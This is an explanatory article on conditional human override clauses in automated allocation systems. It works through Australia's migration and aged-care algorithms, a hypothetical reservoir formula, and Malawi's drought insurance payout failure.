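# Conditional human override clauses in automated allocation systems, and how they become unusable

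## What is a conditional override clause, and when is it unusable?

An automated allocation system uses a fixed rule to set each share of something, such as water, electricity, money or hours of care, without a fresh decision on the case. The rule may run as software, or it may be a written formula that officials have to apply as it stands. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, lists timeliness, efficient use of resources and consistency among the reasons public bodies have to like such systems.

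Fixed rules sometimes give bad results, so many automated allocation systems allow an override, a human decision that replaces the system's result in a case or suspends its rule for a time. A conditional override clause is a legal provision that permits an override only if a stated condition, called its trigger, holds. Such a clause can stay in force for decades without helping anyone because the cases that need a human decision don't meet the condition.

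The subject has no settled name. Administrative lawyers write about powers of substitution and rules that fetter discretion, economists about escape clauses, and engineers about human oversight. Auditors and ombudsmen often use no general term and just report that somebody could not get a decision changed. The evidence therefore has to come from all these literatures.

### An everyday example

Australian law allows the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, to have computer programs make decisions under the social security law. A program's decision counts as the Secretary's own. The department uses automation for decisions about payments, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

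In an invented example, a benefit pays $400 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A computer program pays $300 to a woman who earns $300, and no official looks at her case. Then her employer discovers that it has underpaid her for months and transfers $2,100 in one payment. The program subtracts $1,000 from $400 and pays her nothing that fortnight, although she owes most of the back pay to her landlord. The program has applied the rule correctly to accurate figures. An official who may pay her anyway has an override.

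Three other remedies resemble an override. The first is input correction, which means changing the data and running the system again. If the woman had typed $3,000 instead of $300, an official could fix the entry and the program would calculate the correct payment. But the official could not change the result directly, so input correction doesn't help someone whose data are already right.

Review means reconsidering a decision after a person or program has made it. The same body may do this, or an outside one such as a tribunal. Review can lead to a better result, but it comes later, and the formula may bind the reviewer too, in which case the woman with the back pay gets zero again. Review and override can be hard to tell apart. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) tells agencies to work out whether a human decision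 that replaces a computer's is itself open to review on the merits.

Finally, an exemption is part of the rule itself. For example, the benefit formula could count back pay in the weeks when the person earned it, and the program would then apply that provision to everybody without a human decision. Exemptions work well for the cases that a drafter foresaw, and overrides are for the rest.

### The parts of the clause

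The trigger gets the most attention. It can be a threshold, such as a reservoir level, that anyone can check on a gauge, or a finding, such as one of exceptional circumstances, that a person must examine the case to make. The system can't be relied on to flag these cases itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for passing the case to a human.

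The holder is the person or body entitled to use the override. An adviser is not a holder. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades. It set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Scope covers whether the holder may replace the system's result with any decision or only with certain ones. Procedure covers the steps involved, such as a certificate, a hearing or a report to parliament. A deadline may be the last day on which the holder can act or the day by which the holder must act, and only the second kind helps a person who is waiting.

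Most override clauses say that the holder "may" act. Whether the holder must consider requests to act is a separate question. Without a duty to consider them, the holder can leave a request unopened without breaking any law.

### A specimen: section 495B

Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act 1958 has nearly all of these parts. It follows section 495A, which LSJ dates to 2001 and which lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under designated parts of migration law. The Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News, a news site for the international education sector, that it had used computer-assisted processes for more than 20 years, including for decisions to grant visas (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). A visa is not a share of anything, so section 495B is used here as an example of drafting, not of allocation.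 The wording below is from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Migration Act 1958* (2024), as of 29 March 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Migration Act 1958* entry lists the Act as a whole as in force, with a latest version dated October 2026.

The section allows the Minister to replace a program's decision with a new one only if a certificate relating to both the program and the decision states that the program "was not functioning correctly". The Minister cannot use this power merely because the decision was wrong.

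The Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide*, a judge's paper on automated government decisions, lists three sources of wrong results: errors in the input, errors in the programming, and errors in translating complex law into code. A programming error easily fits the words of section 495B. A translation error is arguable, since the program does what its programmers intended but not what Parliament enacted, and a cautious official might hesitate to certify a malfunction. An input error fits badly, because a program that computes the right answer from a wrong figure is functioning correctly in the ordinary sense of those words. Where the data, code and translation are all sound but the rule itself gives a bad result, as with the back pay, the trigger plainly does not apply. This is a reading of the text and not a court ruling, but it is hard to see how a more generous reading would cover a bad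 rule.

A missed trigger is a case that needs intervention but does not meet the condition, while a false opening is a case that meets the condition but needs no intervention. Section 495B can also produce false openings, because a program may malfunction and still happen to reach the right decision.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a real case of an input error. A man it calls Mr D was refused a protection visa, then won before a tribunal, which sent his application back to the department. Another division of the same tribunal, dealing with his family's applications, later found that it had no jurisdiction over his because the tribunal had already decided it. The department's record showed this finding but not the reason for it. In October 2023, that entry led the system to cancel his bridging visa, the temporary visa he held in the meantime,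 under a provision for people who had not validly applied for review.

The software seems to have done what its rule required with the entry it had. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report does not mention section 495B, and the cancellation may not be among the decisions that section covers. If it was, a certificate of malfunction would have been awkward to write. The obvious remedy was to correct the entry, and Mr D's lawyer gave the department the tribunal decision it needed to do so. The department instead told him to apply for a new visa, and then rejected two applications. It answered his complaints by saying, among other things, that a decision once made "cannot be reviewed". His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months, until a third application succeeded. The Ombudsman judged the cancellation unlawful, and the department agreed to examine why the correction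 took so long and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

The rest of section 495B is generous in some respects and restrictive in others. The Minister holds the override, but section 496 allows the Minister to delegate powers under the Act in writing, so the override need not wait for one person. Section 351 of the same Act, in the older version that appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Sections 351 and 417 of the Migration Act 1958*, had a very wide trigger. The Minister could replace a tribunal's decision whenever he or she thought it in the public interest. But only the Minister personally could use that power, so it could still be unavailable if the Minister could not get to the requests. This makes it important in practice who reads them. The High Court of Australia considered a Minister's instructions to departmental officers on that matter in *Davis v Minister for Immigration,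 Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs*.

A new decision under section 495B must be more favourable to the applicant, and it must be one that the same provision of migration law originally allowed. The Minister therefore cannot use the section to take back a visa that a faulty program granted by mistake, or to grant a visa that the law does not allow. The section prescribes no procedure apart from the certificate. It also sets no deadline, so the Minister can still correct old errors, but applicants have no date by which to expect a correction.

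The most important provision for someone outside the department is that the Minister has no duty to consider using the power, "whether he or she is requested to do so by the applicant" or by anyone else. An applicant might therefore have a certificate proving that the program malfunctioned, and propose an obviously better decision, but still have no right under the section to make anyone consider the case.

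In more recent drafting advice, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects a law that authorises automated decisions to let the person who arranges for the system substitute their own decision if satisfied that the system's decision is "not the correct or preferable one". That trigger concerns the result, so it would cover a wrong input or a mistranslated rule without any argument about what counts as a malfunction. It is less clear whether it would help with the back pay, since a holder who must stay within the formula has no better decision to substitute. Under the advice, agencies need only think about including time limits and a duty to consider. The advice is also guidance for people instructing drafters, not official policy, though the Attorney-General's Department is developing legislation for a standard framework that individual Acts could adopt.

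### When nobody uses the override

Suppose that a department reports no use at all of a clause like section 495B in twenty years. What follows? By itself, very little.

Perhaps no case needed it. The programs ran well, the data were clean, and the rule suited the people to whom it applied.

A count of zero may also mean that the clause prevented the cases it was meant for. Officials who know that a superior can replace a result have a reason to correct the figures before the result goes out, and programmers may test more carefully if a certificate could expose a fault. Economists who study escape clauses take such effects seriously.

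The remaining possibility is that cases did need intervention but the holder could not use the override, because the trigger did not cover them or the power became usable too late. Availability is the share of cases needing intervention in which the holder can lawfully use the override in time. An override is practically unusable when it exists in law but its availability is close to zero, which is true only under this last possibility.

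The word "lawfully" distinguishes this failure from simple reluctance. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category. According to EDPS, they also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. On that account, most of the problem came from working conditions and management, not from the wording of a trigger. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: a technical means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. A conditional clause can by itself remove the agency to override, leaving an official with no lawful way to intervene even when the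 other three conditions are met.

A count of how often the clause is used is not enough to tell the explanations apart. The most useful additional data would come from a random sample of files, reassessed by people who are free to ask whether the result was acceptable and who set their standard before checking whether the trigger applied. Figures from before the clause existed, or from a similar system without one, would help with the question of behaviour.

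| Why nobody used the override | Sampled cases that needed intervention | Share of those in which the holder could have acted in time | Bad results before and after the clause came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case needed it | Almost none | Too few to tell | Low before, low after |
| Its existence changed behaviour | Almost none | Too few to tell | High before, low after |
| The holder could not use it | Many | Almost none | High before, high after |

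If the sample contained many bad results and the holder could have acted in most of those cases, the cause would be the holder's reluctance to act, as in the Polish case, and widening the trigger would not fix it. A log of requests would help confirm this if it recorded dates and reasons for refusal and included requests that nobody considered. Such a log may well not exist where the holder has no duty to consider requests.

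Complaints are a poor substitute for the sample. Mr D had a lawyer, complained to the department several times and then went to the Ombudsman, but someone who gave up after the first refusal would appear only in the files.

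## How can an override be out of reach when it is needed?

An override can be unavailable because its trigger doesn't hold or because the decision comes too late. Availability is therefore the product of two factors:

Availability = P(T | N) × P(R | T, N)

N means that a case needs intervention, T that the trigger holds, and R that a response comes in time. The vertical bar means "given". The trigger factor, P(T | N), is the share of cases needing intervention in which the trigger holds. The response factor, P(R | T, N), is the share of those triggered cases that reach the holder, with the procedure complete, while a decision can still help. The override was available if the holder reads the file in time and says no, in which case any fault lies in the holder's judgment, but it wasn't available if nobody opens the file.

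Both factors concern only the cases that need intervention, so the figures a department has at hand may not measure them well. If one year in five is bad and the trigger holds in one year in five, these may be the same years, or the trigger may hold only in good ones. Even if a department answers every qualifying request within a week, which puts its response factor close to one, the override's availability is still close to zero if hardly any bad cases qualify.

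### A reservoir clause

Imagine a reservoir that supplies a town and several irrigation districts. Each October, software uses a binding formula to calculate their shares for the season. The minister for water may replace the shares if storage is below 30% of capacity and the software has raised an error flag. The new shares take effect only when the minister signs an order.

Experts reviewing 40 years judge that 10 needed intervention. Storage was below 30% in only 4 of the 10. In the other 6, the reservoir held enough water, but the shares were bad for some other reason. In one of those years, for example, the town's wells had failed and the formula ignored wells.

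The software also raised its flag in 2 of the 4 dry years, because a gauge had stopped working. In the other 2, the gauges worked but the formula gave a bad result from good data, which the software does not check for. The minister could therefore act only in the 2 flagged years, and signed the order in time in one of them. In the other, the minister was abroad, nobody else could sign, and the order arrived three weeks after the farmers had planted.

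The trigger factor is 2 in 10 and the response factor is 1 in 2, so availability is 1 in 10.

Each condition has a sensible defence. A hydrologist would require storage to be low, because bad shares hurt most when water is short. A programmer would require the flag, to stop politicians from meddling with correct results. A lawyer would say that taking away somebody's water should require a minister's signature. Each condition lets through about half of the cases that reach it (4 of 10, then 2 of 4, then 1 of 2), so together they make the clause fail nine times out of ten, although nobody proposed that.

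The order of the conditions also limits how much a repair can help. If the minister always signed in time, the override would be available in 2 years out of 10. Dropping the flag as well would raise that to 4. Better software or paperwork could not raise it further, because the reservoir held too much water in the other 6 years.

### Missed triggers and false openings

The obvious answer is to loosen the trigger, but that has a price. Suppose that in the 30 years that needed no intervention, storage was low in 5, and the software raised its flag in 1 of those 5 and in 7 others. Suppose also that it raised the flag in 3 of the 6 bad years with plenty of storage. The drafter then has these choices:

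| Trigger | Missed triggers in the 10 years that needed intervention | False openings in the 30 years that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low storage and a flag | 8 | 1 |
| Low storage | 6 | 5 |
| Low storage or a flag | 3 | 12 |

With these two signals, every change that makes the override available in another bad year also makes it available in more good years. Only better information, such as a reading from the town's wells, could reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

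People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about how common false openings are, because the rate depends on what they are counted against. *Towards a Sustainable Agricultural Credit Guarantee Scheme* (2020), which deals with loans to farmers, counts false drought declarations as a proportion of all declarations. An opponent of the clause will prefer that measure, because 1 of the 3 openings under the strictest trigger in the table is false. The same trigger opens falsely in only 1 in 30 of the years that needed no intervention.

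How loose the trigger should be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let M be the harm from a missed trigger, F the harm from a false opening, and p the chance, on the evidence available, that the case needs intervention. The expected harm is pM if the clause stays closed and (1 − p)F if it opens, so opening is better whenever p exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed trigger does nine times as much harm as a false opening, the clause should open at any chance of need above 10%, and most of its openings could then be false.

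Insurers who base payouts on an index, such as the average yield of an area, face a similar choice. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) works through an example with 50 farms and finds that the more weight an insurer gives to losses it fails to cover, the more it should pay at every value of the index. Some of that extra money goes to farms that lost little.

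An override has an advantage here because a false opening only permits a human decision and pays nobody. The holder can look at the case and leave the result alone. This makes F smaller and favours a looser trigger. F is still not zero, since farmers who relied on the formula when they planted now have to worry about what the minister will do, and their neighbours have a reason to lobby.

### Averages

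A trigger can measure the right thing and still come too late. Suppose a government may suspend the time limit on unemployment benefit when the average unemployment rate over the past 12 months exceeds 10%. After years at 4%, unemployment jumps to 13% when a large industry collapses, and it stays there. The average doesn't exceed 10% until the ninth month, so the government can't suspend the limit before then.

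After k months at the new rate, the average is (13k + 4(12 − k))/12, or 4 + 0.75k. It reaches exactly 10% in the eighth month, but the trigger requires more than 10%, so it is first met in the ninth month, when the average is 10.75%. By then, a worker whose benefit ran out after six months has gone about three months without it.

If the rate falls back to 4% after eight months, the trigger condition is never met. If the slump lasts a year or more, the average stays above 10% for three months after it ends. The same formula therefore blocks the override at the start of a slump and wrongly allows it after the slump ends.

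The drafter chose an average because monthly figures fluctuate and one odd survey shouldn't suspend a law. But 12 months is a long time to wait for that assurance. A three-month average would exceed 10% in the third month. With either average, any delay in publishing the figures adds to the wait.

### Triggers that measure the wrong thing

A drafter who wants an override for extreme years may set the threshold at the worst value on record. If the record covers 30 years, the years are independent and the climate is stable, the chance that next year will be worse than all of them is 1 in 31, because each of the 31 years is equally likely to be the worst. Harm usually starts well before conditions reach a record, so the override can be unavailable when people need it. If officials also move the threshold to the new record after each extreme year, the override becomes harder to trigger, even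 though that year showed such conditions can occur.

Other clauses have a reasonable threshold but measure the wrong quantity. Malawi, where most people farm small rain-fed plots, once had a four-year scheme that used contracts on the international market to protect its maize crop against drought. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, explains why the scheme never paid out despite droughts. The contracts used a national average, and whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from crossing the threshold. For example, if the south gets 60% of its normal rain and an equally large north gets 130%, the national average is 95% even though the south has lost its harvest.

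The reservoir's error flag depends on the system recognising its own limits, which the EDPS warned that automated systems often cannot do. Software can detect faults its programmers anticipated, such as a dead gauge or an impossible reading, but not an assumption that everyone involved got wrong. A human override is most useful in those cases. A flag may therefore work well in tests, where engineers introduce known faults, but hardly ever appear in the years when an override is needed. An outside measurement, such as a count of dry taps, would not rely on the software's assumptions.

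### Powers that stop short

The remaining failures occur after the condition for an override has been met. They are easiest to see in hypothetical cases, because a published statute shows who holds the override power but not what happened when people requested an override.

Some powers, like the one in section 495B, can change a result in only one direction. This protects people who have relied on a result, but it causes trouble when the resource is limited. Suppose the reservoir formula gives one district too much water and another too little. A minister who may raise shares but not lower them can help the second district only with water that the formula hasn't allocated, and in a dry year there may be none. If half of all bad results need a cut and half need an increase, a one-way power can't correct half of them, whether or not its trigger is met.

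A holder who cannot delegate can become a bottleneck. The Australian disability bill, covered in the next section, includes a non-delegable power of this kind. If 300 qualifying requests arrive each month and the minister can read 30, the response factor cannot be higher than 1 in 10, and the backlog grows by 270 a month. Widening the trigger would only lengthen the queue. Staff will also have to choose which 30 files the minister sees, so officials without the power decide most of the cases. The same rule is much less of a problem for a reservoir, where one order a year covers everybody.

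If the holder of the override power has no duty to answer requests, an applicant may never receive a refusal that they could challenge. A duty to consider requests helps less than it seems to if it sets no deadline, because the holder can put off considering them indefinitely.

Finally, the holder may make the decision but have no way to carry it out. An official signs an order to pay a family $400, but the payment program has no field for an amount that it didn't calculate. If a programmer changes the figure in the database, the overnight run may change it back. Software can even omit a discretion that the law gives officials, as a later section on benefits describes. Officials in this position are tempted to enter false data, such as zero earnings, so that the program pays the right amount. The family gets its money, but a later check may treat the false entry as fraud.

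### Malawi's drought insurance

Missed triggers are easier to study in insurance, where a contract states the trigger in advance and someone else may count the losses. Parametric insurance pays when a measured index crosses an agreed threshold, without an assessment of the actual damage. Insurers call a mismatch between the trigger and the loss "basis risk".

*Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* (2024) scores a payout without a loss as 1, a loss without a payout as −1, and the other two combinations as 0. In the terms used here, 1 is a false opening and −1 is a missed trigger. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices under Heterogeneous Renewable* (2026) adds that below the threshold the insured gets nothing, however large the loss. A better index can therefore fit payments more closely to losses once the trigger holds, and it can make the trigger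 more likely to hold for those with large losses. The second improvement raises the trigger factor.

A company affiliated with African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency, sells drought insurance to governments. Malawi paid $4.7m for a policy covering the 2015–16 growing season. Like a conditional override clause, the policy would provide help only if a stated condition held. Software called Africa RiskView calculated whether the condition was met. People chose the software's settings beforehand and had to approve a spending plan before any payout.

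The model compares satellite rainfall estimates, in ten-day blocks, with the water a reference crop needs over its growing period. Where the crop gets too little, the model uses fixed population data to estimate how many people the drought affects and converts that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi's policy, as Reeves describes it, would pay if a drought affected more than 1.39 million people, with a response cost above $58.58m. He calculates that the payment would be about 27% of the cost above that amount, up to $30m.

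In April 2016, Malawi's president declared a state of emergency because of drought. In May, a national committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's estimate at the end of the season was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in two central districts, but the committee's field studies found the south was worst affected.

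The two totals measure slightly different things. The model was meant to estimate only the effect of that season's poor rain, while the committee counted everyone short of food, including some who may have been hungry because of earlier floods or high prices. The gap of more than 300 to 1 therefore exaggerates the model's error. But even if only a quarter of the committee's total was due to the drought, that would have exceeded the trigger of 1.39 million, which the model's estimate did not reach.

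The model's estimate had been much higher earlier in the season. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which a consortium of consultants carried out with British aid money, gives the mid-season estimate as 2 million people in one passage and 4 million in another. Either number would have cleared the threshold. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell sharply. The Malawian official who coordinated the work with ARC refused to sign the end-of-season report, as did other members of the technical group, because it didn't match the ruined crops they could see.

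ARC and members of the group checked three districts in April and May. A consultant from an agricultural research centre then studied five districts and surveyed the whole country in August and September. African Risk Capacity (2016) announced the result on 14 November. The model had assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day type.

How quickly maize matures can matter a great deal to a model that adds up water over the life of the crop. Late rain can rescue slow maize after a dry spell. ARC explained that the fast maize was flowering when a three-week dry spell struck, and the rain that followed came too late for it. After ARC changed the crop in the model's settings, the estimate of people affected rose to about 2 million. The company issued an amended policy, which paid Malawi about $8.1m.

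The government had helped cause the change in crops. Expecting an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to bring drought to southern Africa, it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and gave free seed to about 1.8 million people. If the official explanation is right, this precaution against drought helped make the drought insurance fail. *Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* (2021) mentions the opposite problem, in which farmers with rainfall insurance grow drought-tolerant crops and the index can signal a loss even though the harvest survives.

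ARC maintained that its model was sound and that the input was wrong, which is probably part of the truth. But e-Pact found that the consultant's report, which ARC never published, described low yields for both fast- and slow-maturing maize. The report also cited heat as a cause, which the model did not account for, and 53% of the farmers said that high temperatures had made the dry spells worse. According to Reeves, an earlier analysis by ARC had found that changing the crop raised the estimate, but not by enough for a payout.

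Reeves also points to the policy's benchmark, which was the median of the previous five seasons. Most of those seasons had been drier than the long-run average, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry. More would have counted under a ten-year benchmark.

e-Pact concluded that the crop assumption was a convincing part of the cause, but could not confirm that it was the whole cause. That seems the right verdict. The figure of 2 million came from the same model, run again by people who knew that the first answer was too low, and a search of that kind is apt to stop at the first correction that closes the gap. The miss itself is much better established than its cause, since ARC accepted that the first result did not match conditions on the ground and replaced it.

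ARC replaced it without an override clause. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing payout decisions. One senior official told him that ARC's secretariat had refused a review and that the government then had to persuade the board. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop.

Malawi's plan for using the insurance assumed that the money would come in May 2016 and that food distribution would begin by August. The money came in January 2017 and covered about 2% of the $395m that the government and the UN thought the response would cost. A perfect trigger would have paid for some food while food was scarce, but it would not have prevented the emergency, because even the maximum payment would have covered less than 8% of the cost.

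### Delay after the mismatch is known

In 2019 ARC adopted principles for such cases. If an independent assessment confirms that the model missed a drought, ARC will pay anyway and aims to do so within four weeks. This is close to a conditional override clause triggered by that confirmation.

The clause was soon tested in the second half of 2021, when a satellite rainfall dataset from a US government agency lost quality and the model missed a severe drought that ground stations and other satellites had detected. The problem affected Burkina Faso, Niger, Mauritania and Côte d'Ivoire, which all had ARC policies. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, report that ARC had to wait for the agency to confirm the fault and then negotiated with its own insurers over their contribution. Mauritania's government learned in November 2021 to expect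 a payout and received the money in July 2022.

Most of the delay in the response factor had more ordinary causes. Across 16 drought payouts between 2020 and 2023, the median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days. Excluding countries where the model had missed the drought, the median was 68 days, still more than double ARC's target of 30. Ward and colleagues trace much of this to the spending plan. A technical committee reviews the plan, then a peer review body does, and then a board has ten days to object. Plans took an average of 60 days to go from draft to approval. There is good reason for these checks, which exist so that governments spend the money on people who need it, but it is less clear why so many of them have to wait until after the drought.

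Making corrections too easy can also cause problems. Ward and colleagues found that ARC's willingness to listen had helped it keep governments' trust, but that some people now thought payouts were negotiable. A government that expects to win an appeal has less reason to get the settings right beforehand, and payments that depend on appeals are neither quick nor predictable. Better triggers would reduce the need for appeals, and in KT Press' *Africa needs stronger agricultural financing to withstand climate shocks* (2026), ARC's Director General still calls for better data and insurance design.

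Malawi's trigger later improved. The country gave up its policy after the 2015–16 season but later returned, and by 2022 it had four regional policies with separate triggers, according to *Malawi Receives Climate Risk Insurance Pay-Out To Help Drought-Affected Households*. A national figure could no longer hide a drought in one region. That year the trigger worked, and ARC paid the government on 23 June. The first households got help in November, about when they would have got it without the insurance.

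Flood money has moved faster. After floods in late December 2025, a regional programme run by ARC's insurance company sent Malawi $2.375m within seven business days of the government's request, according to Club of Mozambique's *Rapid flood response funding Malawi and Mozambique secure over USD 22.3 million*. That period excludes the time the government took to make the request and the time the money took to reach anyone in a flooded district.

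## What happened to the override in Australian aged care and disability funding?

Australia's health department removed an override in home care for older people just before a new funding algorithm came into force, whereas African Risk Capacity added a way to correct its model after the model had failed. The department has been adding partial replacements for the override since. The case is unusually well documented because the department has released internal emails and talking points under freedom of information law.

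The program, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so older people can stay in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025, along with a new Aged Care Act. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

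### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. When needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests for areas such as mobility, cognition and depression.

The answers then go into a classification algorithm. Papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describe three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how far the person's current help meets those needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

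Suppose two men both need help to shower. One has a daughter who comes every morning and the other lives alone, so the second layer gives the man who lives alone a higher result. If he also has a problem that makes his care harder, the third layer may raise his result again.

The algorithm classifies the person as ineligible for ongoing home support, or assigns them to a separate program of basic home help or to one of eight Support at Home levels. When Support at Home began, the levels ranged from roughly $11,000 a year at level 1 to $78,000 at level 8. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the classification under section 78 of the Act.

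Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, which weight each factor according to a statistical analysis of past data. The Rules do not include these equations, so a person with the Rules and a copy of their own answers could not always work out which level they should get.

The department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data. The firm's opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them, and it thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before funding depended on it. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

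Taylor Fry also found that the two incontinence tests and the depression test were each taken by under 3% of the people in the trial, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. That leaves data from at most about 660 people per test for estimating how much these conditions should count.

Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when assessors use them together. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, three tests would all be right in 86% of cases, and all 11 in 57%. But many assessments need far fewer than 11 tests, and a small error in one may not change the level, so the argument is a reason to check the results but not an estimate of how many are wrong.

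### The override button

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to stop assessors from overriding the IAT dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The IAT came into use later, in July 2024, yet guidance from May 2025 still promised an override.

The department's emails show that officials worked out the legal position very late. On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the start, they settled dot points on the override. Delegates decide the classification, but the Act requires them to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. On 19 October, officials were still commenting on example scenarios. By the end of the month, the department's position in its talking points was that section 81-10 does not allow a delegate to approve an ongoing level different from the algorithm's.

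A new edition of the assessors' manual, due out just before the program began, let assessors use the override only to recommend a short-term pathway, such as restorative care or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care if they were not also recommending ongoing support at home. They could not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 or to make an exception for First Nations people, for whom the department suggested culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

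The remaining override clause depended on the type of care, not on whether the algorithm had judged the person's needs correctly. It can't be triggered for someone who needs ongoing help at home and gets too low a level.

The button stayed in the software and still allowed the change, but assessors had no authority to make it. An assessor who pressed the button would be asked for a reason. The department said it would monitor the button's use from 1 November and raise any improper use with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

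Treating these entries as a compliance problem also made poor use of information. An assessor who overrides a level and gives a reason records a trained person's disagreement with the algorithm in a specific case, at the time of the decision. The department said it would monitor the algorithm's results and welcomed feedback, but it discouraged these entries, which would have been the easiest feedback to count.

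### Corrections and reviews

A delegate could still request a correction to an assessor's mistake within 42 days of the original decision. The older person, or a registered supporter, had 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider. Egan (2026) reports in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that a change to the IAT in June 2026 made it possible to correct assessment errors.

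Correcting the inputs can fix a wrongly ticked box, but it doesn't help when the answers are accurate but the result is still wrong. It also puts assessors in an awkward position, because their clinical judgement counts only in the answers. An assessor who overstates a client's needs may get the client the right level, but the department then refines its algorithm on false data.

Review has a similar limit. If section 81-10 binds the reviewer as well as the delegate, the same answers will produce the same level, and an older person can win only by showing that an answer was wrong.

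*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, cites Senate evidence of 834 review requests by March 2026 and a 50% rise in demand for advocacy services. By early June there had been 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Reviewers had finalised 606 of the 989, but the published outcome categories do not add up to 606, so a reliable success rate cannot be calculated from them.

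The rise is large, but it doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong. Requests could also have risen because the program was new, newspapers were writing about it, and people who would once have persuaded an assessor now had to write to the department. Yet there were only 834 requests, against 200,000 or more assessments completed in 2024–25. Many people with a wrong level will never have made a request, because it is hard for someone who is frail, ill or living alone to lodge one in writing within 28 days.

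### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on the IAT on 26 October 2026, a year after he had criticised automated cancellations of jobseeker payments. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate.

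Orange City Life quotes his explanation that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" central parts of the legal scheme it had set up. That would explain how guidance could include a promise of an override a year after the government had decided against one. It is a more ordinary explanation than concealment, and the hurried emails of October 2025 fit it.

Other findings concerned secrecy. Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, a government scheme whose automated system miscalculated welfare debts. One was that people should be able to seek review and read a plain-language explanation, and that the government should publish the rules and algorithms its automated systems apply. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

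He said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A departmental official had written in October 2025 that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because the department could see the equations and show them to anyone it chose, but an older person or a family doctor could not see them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

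UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays an account in *The Guardian*, says the report also found that the department did not enforce its contractual requirements for quality control or check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This is a problem for the department, which defends the algorithm partly by pointing to the clinical skill that goes into the answers. It is also a problem for those who want to give assessors an override, because they are relying on the same people.

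Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important for the override is legislation to let delegates substitute a decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also recommended a full review of the law on needs assessment and the rules behind the algorithm, better explanations of how to challenge a result, and stronger audits. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account, reports that he also wanted an independent clinical evaluation.

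That last request reflects a gap in the evidence. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Statements that many results were inappropriate, including one in the Orange City Life article, therefore rest on complaints and the concerns of people in the field. SocialMag describes one such complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. The case is troubling, but it cannot show how common such waits are.

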